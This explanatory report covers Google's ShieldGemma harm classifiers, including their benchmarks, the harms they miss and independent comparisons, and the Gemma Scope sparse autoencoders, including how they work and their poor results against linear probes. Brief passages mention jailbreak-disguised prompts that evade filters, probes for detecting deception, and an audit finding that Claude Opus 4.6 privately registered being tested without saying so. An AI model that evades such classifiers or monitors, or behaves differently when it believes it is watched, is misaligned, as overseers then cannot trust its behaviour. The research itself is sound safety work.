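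Google also left Llama Guard 3, the latest version of its main rival, out of the comparison. NAND Research (2024) lists it among the safety tools that Meta released with Llama 3.1, and the licence reproduced in PaddleNLP's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* dates that release to 23 July 2024, eight days before Google's post. Google had little time to add the new version, but it had therefore not tested its claim against the current competition.

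*OpenGuardrails* (2025) gives later F1 scores for ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B on six English tests. ShieldGemma scores higher on the two public tests that Google used, with 82.1 against 79.5 on one and 69.4 against 53.8 on the other. On the other four, Llama Guard 3 averages 81.0 and ShieldGemma 70.2. ShieldGemma was therefore among the best classifiers of its time on some kinds of text, but "industry-leading" was too strong a description.

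### Which harms does it miss?

ShieldGemma covers less than Gemma's own safety policies. The policies in Google's technical report for Gemma 2 also cover child sexual exploitation, harmful disclosure of personal data and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. A developer who relies on ShieldGemma's four advertised policies has no dedicated check for a chatbot that reveals someone's social security number. Google also trained the classifiers on two further harms, violence and obscenity, but reports no separate results for them. The test data contained only 70 examples of violence and 40 of obscenity.

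Developers can write their own policy because it is part of the template. For the OpenAI Moderation test, Zeng and colleagues replaced their own definitions with OpenAI's, which include self-harm as a separate category. ShieldGemma's good results on that test suggest that it can apply policies close to those it learned, but developers would still need to test any policy that covers a very different subject.

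*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reports that ShieldGemma 27B flagged only 6% of English prompts asking for misinformation and none in Igbo, a Nigerian language. Llama Guard 3 8B flagged more. Google never advertised ShieldGemma as a misinformation filter, so the result is evidence of narrow coverage, not of poor accuracy on the four harms it did advertise.

Zeng and colleagues also warn that the classifiers may miss harm that depends on cultural context. Languages other than English seem to be a smaller problem, despite the English training data. In a multilingual comparison in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), ShieldGemma 9B averages 86.0, compared with 80.1 for WildGuard and 87.1 for the best result. It scores 90.3 in English, 86.2 in Arabic and 82.7 in Chinese.

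### What did independent tests find?

Three comparisons from 2025 and 2026 include several ShieldGemma models and newer rivals. *OpenGuardrails* covers six sets of English prompts. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 classifiers on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts in nine risk categories. Many of the prompts were disguised to get past filters, and three large language models voted on the labels. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) used three sets of prompts and three of responses, with a fixed threshold of 0.5. *Safety Reconstructed* and *OpenGuardrails* each introduce a competing classifier, which ranks first in that paper's comparison. The table gives F1 scores, averaged where a comparison uses several test sets.

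| Comparison | ShieldGemma 2B | ShieldGemma 9B | ShieldGemma 27B | Llama Guard 3 8B | WildGuard | Qwen3Guard 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OpenGuardrails* | – | 72.0 | 72.1 | 76.2 | 83.6 | 83.9 |
| Wu and colleagues, prompts | 49.4 | 60.5 | – | 73.1 | 86.4 | 88.4 |
| Lek and colleagues | 35.3 | 74.6 | 35.7 | 78.1 | 84.8 | 82.8 |

WildGuard, which was already available when Google made its claim, beats ShieldGemma in all three comparisons. One of the six test sets in *OpenGuardrails* is WildGuard's own, but WildGuard still leads the 9B ShieldGemma by 82.5 to 75.6 when that set is excluded. A likely reason for its lead is the amount of training data. Wu and colleagues list 10,500 examples for ShieldGemma, about 87,000 for WildGuard and 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard, a newer classifier from Alibaba. They caution that data quality and other training details may also matter.

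ShieldGemma's errors differed between tests. Lek and colleagues found that the 2B and 27B models flagged too little. On some responses, the main cause was the threshold. The 2B had an AU-PRC of 90.9 on one set but an F1 of only 26.2, so it ranked the responses well but scored most of the harmful ones below the threshold of 0.5, and a lower threshold would have caught many more.

The threshold can't explain all the differences, however. On ToxicChat, the 2B's AU-PRC was 59.7, compared with 77.8 in Google's test, and the 27B's was 63.7, compared with 81.1. The 9B's results were close to Google's on both public sets. The 27B is unlikely to be so much worse than the 9B, so the researchers probably ran the 2B and 27B differently from Google.

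In a test by Wu and colleagues, ShieldGemma made the opposite error, wrongly flagging a larger share of safe text than it missed of unsafe text. Both ShieldGemma models scored well below the F1 of about 73 that a filter would get by flagging every prompt, since 57% of the prompts were unsafe. The setup may partly explain these poor scores, because Wu and colleagues report settings for generating text, with a limit of 1,024 tokens, whereas Google recommends reading only the Yes and No probabilities. The exact scores are therefore weak evidence, though the ranking agrees with the other two comparisons.

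Google warned that ShieldGemma may be too cautious and block useful responses. Lek and colleagues tested this with harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a mosquito. ShieldGemma 9B allowed 89.8% of them, compared with 80.2% for Qwen3Guard 8B and 77.0% for WildGuard. The 2B and 27B versions allowed about 98%, but this is less impressive because they flagged so little elsewhere.

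The separate template for responses also seems to help. Lek and colleagues tested 250 pairs in which the same safe response was attached to a safe prompt and to an unsafe one. The unsafe prompt never made ShieldGemma more likely to flag the response, but it raised Qwen3Guard's flagging rate by 42 percentage points and WildGuard's by 31. A classifier that mistakes an unsafe prompt for an unsafe response would block a chatbot's polite refusal of a harmful request.

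In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), ShieldGemma 2B, the smallest model, blocked more than 98% of harmful medical queries and only 1.3% of harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 1B blocked a similar share of the harmful queries but 6.4% of the harmless ones. ShieldGemma 2B's results vary widely between studies, so developers should test it on messages from their own product before choosing a threshold.

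Wu and colleagues found that all 18 classifiers, including those that did best on ordinary prompts, became unreliable when a prompt's harmful meaning was hard to recognise on the surface. Adding ShieldGemma to an app reduces accidental harm and casual misuse, but a user who deliberately tries to evade it may still succeed.

Researchers now have stronger classifiers to compare with. *PGuard* (November 2026) uses eight external classifiers as baselines, including WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4, but not ShieldGemma. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* presents an open-weight classifier with 3 billion parameters that handles several kinds of media and, according to Mistral, outperforms models up to seven times its size.

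### ShieldGemma 2 and the MLCommons work

ShieldGemma 2, which Google launched with Gemma 3 on 12 March 2025, is a fine-tuned version of the 4B Gemma 3 model. It checks images for sexually explicit content, dangerous content and violence, using the same Yes/No formula as the original ShieldGemma. It has no standard policy on hate speech or harassment. Kurniawan, Zeng and Mullins (*Safer and Multimodal*, 2025) recommend it for screening both the images users upload to a model and the images a model generates.

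Google changed how it made the training data. According to *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), Google generated about 10,000 images per policy and added 120,000 web images whose captions a text classifier had marked as possibly harmful. A Gemini model, rather than human raters, labeled the images. To train the new model on borderline cases, Google also generated images from prompts that the first ShieldGemma and a larger Gemini-based judge had classified differently.

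The table shows F1 scores on Google's internal test, which has about 500 images for each policy. LlavaGuard is an open image classifier. All four models used Google's policies.

| Policy | ShieldGemma 2 | Gemma 3 4B | GPT-4o mini | LlavaGuard 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 88.6 | 82.5 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
| Dangerous content | 93.7 | 84.2 | 91.0 | 85.8 |
| Violence | 85.0 | 80.1 | 57.3 | 57.0 |

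Google made these test images with its own generation pipeline, which again gives its classifier an advantage. On 603 images from UnsafeBench, a public dataset, ShieldGemma 2 had the best F1 for sexual content, but the score was only 64.2. Google had relabelled the images to fit its policies, which left few positive examples of danger or violence. For those two policies, it reports the share of harmless images that each model correctly passed. ShieldGemma 2 passed 95.9% for violence, the best result, and 88.7% for danger, compared with 93.8% for the ordinary Gemma 3. But it flagged every dangerous image, while Gemma 3 flagged 80%.

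ShieldGemma 2 judges one image at a time. Google does not intend it for conversations that mix text and images, or for images that are harmful only because of the words written on them.

In the July 2024 post, Google also promised to cooperate on industry standards. The post quoted Rebecca Weiss, executive director of MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. She looked forward to Google's continued involvement in the consortium's AI Safety Working Group. MLCommons later presented version 1.0 of its benchmark for AI risk and reliability in *AILuminate* (2025).

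Meta built the MLCommons hazard taxonomy into its classifiers before Google did. The 13 categories of Llama Guard 3 1B follow it, according to Microsoft's *Llama-Guard-3-1B* page. Kurniawan and colleagues hoped to align ShieldGemma 2 with the MLCommons taxonomy for images and text, and to offer smaller sizes and more harm categories. Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* page lists no later version. For text, Google's *ShieldGemma* documentation, updated in January 2026, still directed developers to the three models from July 2024.

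## How much of a model's working does Gemma Scope reveal?

ShieldGemma checks the text that goes into and comes out of a model. Gemma Scope lets researchers examine the numbers the model computes in between by splitting them into parts that people can often name. This splitting loses some information, and when Google DeepMind's own researchers used Gemma Scope to detect harmful requests, a much simpler tool worked better.

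### Why single neurons are hard to read

Gemma 2 processes text in layers. For each token, it carries a list of numbers called the residual stream from one layer to the next, and each layer adds its results to those numbers. In the 2B model, the list has 2,304 numbers. Each layer includes an MLP, which consists of thousands of simple units called neurons.

Neurons are active for many unrelated things, as Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) explains. Researchers had once hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata recalls the most famous counterexample, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition: a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts.

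Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to undo this mixing. They rely on the fact that only a few concepts matter at any moment. For example, a model writing about omelettes needs the concept of eggs but probably not the concept of relativity.

### From activations to latents

Researchers train an SAE separately from the language model. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define it with two formulas:

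f = JumpReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations at one point in the model, and the W and b terms are numbers the SAE learns. The first formula, encoding, computes a value for each latent, or direction in the SAE's dictionary. There are far more latents than activations, with at least 16,384 latents for the 2,304 activations in the 2B model's residual stream. JumpReLU then keeps each value above the latent's own learned threshold and sets the rest to zero. If three latents have the values 0.2, 0.9 and −0.4, and each threshold is 0.5, the result is 0, 0.9 and 0.

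The second formula, decoding, rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its value. Suppose x has only two numbers, (0.5, 0.8), the one active latent has a value of 0.9 and the direction (0.6, 0.8), and b_dec is zero. The rebuilt activations are 0.9 × (0.6, 0.8), or (0.54, 0.72).

Training reduces the following loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

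In the example, the squared error is 0.04² + 0.08² = 0.008. If λ is 0.001, the one active latent adds 0.001, for a loss of 0.009. Activating a second latent would lower the loss only if it reduced the squared error by more than 0.001. A higher λ therefore gives a description of the activations that uses fewer latents but is less accurate.

Early SAEs penalised the size of the latents' values rather than the number of active latents. This made it hard to detect which latents were present without distorting their strength. A threshold separates detecting a latent from estimating its strength.

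### How a latent gets its meaning

Researchers don't choose in advance which concepts an SAE's latents will represent, so a new latent has a number but no description. They infer what it may represent from the passages that activate it most strongly. In one of Google DeepMind's examples, a latent activates on "socks" in "knock their socks off", "nail" in "hit the nail on the head" and "Croesus" in "rich like Croesus". The researchers concluded that it is "apparently related to idioms".

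Such a label is a hypothesis. A common test is to give a language model the label and some new passages, then measure how well it predicts the latent's activity. Many latents have no neat label. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, most of whom also worked on Gemma Scope, wrote in March 2025 that if you type an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia, which hosts the Gemma Scope demo, the latents that activate do not seem to match a clear explanation. They also warn that a good average score can mislead, because a few latents that are active on a large share of tokens may be the hardest to interpret.

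### What Google released

| Model | Layers covered | Places in each layer | Latents per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base | All 26 | Attention, MLP, residual stream | 16,000 and 65,000 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | All 42 | Attention, MLP, residual stream | 16,000 and 131,000 |
| Gemma 2 27B, base | 3 of 46 | Residual stream | 131,000 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 3 of 42 | Residual stream | 16,000 and 131,000 |

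Google also trained SAEs of other sizes, with up to about a million latents each, at a few layers of the 2B and 9B base models. The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, though many of the latents probably overlap. There are more than 2,000 SAEs including versions with different values of λ.

Google stored about 20 pebibytes of activations to train Gemma Scope, roughly a million times the size of English Wikipedia. Training took about 15% of the computing power that Google had used to train Gemma 2 9B, not counting what the 9B model's larger teacher model used. The best argument for the release is that few universities could afford to do this themselves, and now anyone can use the result.

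The table has no SAEs for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, the model that most app developers would use, so researchers have to study it with SAEs trained on the base version. To test whether this works, Lieberum and colleagues had the instruction-tuned 9B model write 1,024 responses, then reconstructed its activations with SAEs trained on each version. The base SAEs disrupted the model's predictions only slightly more than the instruction-tuned ones did, but they reproduced the activations less accurately. The researchers tentatively suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes how much the model uses its existing features, and adds some new ones that matter for chat but have little effect on predicting the next token. If so, the base SAEs could miss some of the features behind chatbot behavior, including behavior that safety researchers want to study.

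### Measuring what the SAE loses

Lieberum and colleagues measure an SAE's accuracy in two ways. Delta loss is the increase in the model's prediction error when the SAE's rebuilt activations replace the real ones. The fraction of variance unexplained is the SAE's squared error divided by the squared error from always guessing the average activation. A value of 0.2 means the SAE fails to account for a fifth of the variation.

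SAE errors raise the delta loss most in the residual stream, because every later layer depends on it. The SAEs did worst on a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings, probably because their training text was mostly English.

A small increase in loss can mean a large drop in ability. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda replied that this seemed true, although converting loss to computing power is hard to do well. Tracing a calculation through several layers requires several SAEs at once, which could add to the error.

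Neither measure shows whether the latents match the concepts the model uses. A larger dictionary usually rebuilds the activations better, but it may do so by splitting one latent into several narrower ones. For example, a latent for punctuation might become separate latents for commas and question marks. There may be no single correct list of concepts.

### Was the transparency unprecedented?

In the July 2024 announcement, which Nanda and Lieberum signed, Google promised "unprecedented transparency" into how its models make decisions. On the same day, Lieberum, Nanda and their colleagues called sparse autoencoders (SAEs) "an immature technique" and wrote that researchers had not agreed on a reliable measure of the quality of SAEs.

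"Unprecedented" is defensible for Gemma Scope's coverage, since earlier work had mostly used tiny models or a single layer of a larger one, and some of the larger models were proprietary. The claim about decisions is much harder to defend. A list of active latents describes what a model represents at one point, but explaining a decision means showing how those latents produce the next ones and finally the answer. Lieberum and colleagues listed this among the problems they hoped others would solve, and one of their open questions was how Gemma 2 2B adds two numbers.

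### The test against linear probes

If SAEs reveal the concepts a model uses, they should help with practical tasks. Smith and colleagues tested this on one task, recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. They compared SAEs with a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Unlike an SAE, a probe needs labelled examples and looks for only one property.

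The researchers used layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and 4,046 training prompts. They disguised some harmful prompts with jailbreaks, wordings designed to get round a model's refusals. They also made harmless prompts that look harmful, such as ones asking how many words a dangerous request contains. The final test had 3,850 prompts from different datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the classifiers' training data.

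They expected the probe to do well on familiar prompts and the SAEs to do better on new ones. A classifier that uses only a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. The opposite happened:

- The linear probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts. This score is the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.
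- The best single latent could not even separate the training examples well.
- About 20 latents together were nearly perfect on familiar prompts, but did distinctly worse than the probe on new ones.
- Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The researchers also trained a probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations. Its score was only 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe's on familiar test prompts, but 0.048 lower on new ones. The SAE had therefore discarded information that mattered for recognising harm in unfamiliar settings.

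The probe's success may matter more to developers than the SAE's failure. ShieldGemma needs a second language model to check for harm, while a probe reuses numbers the chatbot has already computed and adds almost no extra computation.

Other groups had similar results. Smith and colleagues report that Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with linear probes on many kinds of datasets and found that SAEs rarely did better, mainly when many labels were wrong and possibly when there was little data. Apollo Research found that linear probes were also better at detecting deception. An Anthropic team, however, found SAEs slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse, because the team could combine evidence from the whole prompt before classifying it.

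*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026) describes a more direct test, which used synthetic data with known features because nobody knows the true features of a real model. The SAEs recovered only 9% of the known features. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose, but the result is a reason not to assume that a latent with a plausible label is one of the model's own concepts.

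After their probing results, Smith and colleagues gave basic research on SAEs lower priority. They wrote that SAEs were unlikely to be a "magic bullet", though not useless, and suggested that the field had invested too much in them.

### Was probing the right test?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that even a perfect SAE might not beat a probe. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few understandable concepts, which could be false even if the SAE had found every concept correctly. Another commenter added that the model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the one used to label the prompts, so an SAE may find the model's concept while a probe learns the labellers' directly.

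These are good objections to using results from one latent or 20 to measure how well SAEs find concepts. They apply less to the probe on the rebuilt activations, which could use everything the SAE had kept and still lost accuracy. Nanda also replied that probing was only one of his reasons. He said that SAEs had failed at several other tasks and had many known faults, and that most of their few successes seemed contrived or involved discovery.

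Marks thinks that interpretability is most useful when people lack the data to isolate a problem. He and his colleagues had worked with a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies and relies partly on gender. They could find the SAE latents related to gender and remove them without any examples labelled by gender, which a probe would have needed. Marks accepts that the example is weaker than it first seemed, because deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well.

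### What SAEs have been good for

The clearest benefits so far have come from noticing things nobody was looking for. Smith and colleagues checked which latents best separated harmful from harmless prompts while preparing their harmful-intent experiment. One of the best was active on question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, and all the harmful prompts were instructions, so a classifier could have scored well by checking the punctuation. The team removed this and other accidental differences, which also helped the linear probe, so the comparison somewhat understates the value of SAEs.

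Kantamneni and colleagues found in a similar way that many of the official labels in a public grammar dataset were wrong. As a result, a single latent was about as accurate as those labels at predicting whether sentences were grammatical.

In both cases the SAE revealed something about a dataset rather than about the model's decisions. Kantamneni and colleagues could also find accidental patterns without an SAE, by looking at the texts that activated a linear probe most strongly. SAEs are still convenient for this work, particularly when someone else has already trained them.

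### Gemma Scope 2

In December 2025, nine months after publishing its negative results, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2. It covers every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and includes the chat models, which the first release had mostly left out. It also makes much more use of transcoders, which the first release had only for the 2B model. Like an SAE, a transcoder uses a few latents at a time, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of rebuilding the activations it receives. This makes it better suited to tracing how one set of concepts leads to another.

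The release is compatible with the change of direction that Nanda's team had announced on 1 December, although the timing looks odd. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described the team's move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" towards problems whose solutions it could test. The team had never said that SAEs were useless, and had singled out investigating puzzling model behavior as a promising use. Training SAEs is expensive, which is also a reason for a large company to provide them. The additions address weaknesses that the earlier work had exposed, especially the poor coverage of chat models.

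### Interpretability in late 2026

Some researchers now question the original reason for building SAEs. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the early examples. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, have one main function, if strong positive and strong negative activations count separately. He presents this as a working hypothesis. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026), reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert blocks of a newer Qwen model raised its loss by only 2.9%.

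Even a small share of a model's neurons can be a great many to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same 2.9% limit to Gemma 3 and found that the smallest model needs about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000. Neurons also have the same practical weakness as SAEs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, although the neurons need no extra training.

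Another approach is to have a language model describe the activations in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to turn its activations into text and another to rebuild the activations from that text. The design resembles an SAE's, with a written description in place of the list of latents. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model's activations encoded a belief that it was being tested, but its output did not mention this. The descriptions are easy to read, but they are trained only to help rebuild the activations, so researchers have to check important findings by other means.

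On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change similar to Google DeepMind's. For years its main aim had been to break models into understandable components and explain how these work together. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can learn less from reading what they write. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translating activations into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough as a primary line of defense.
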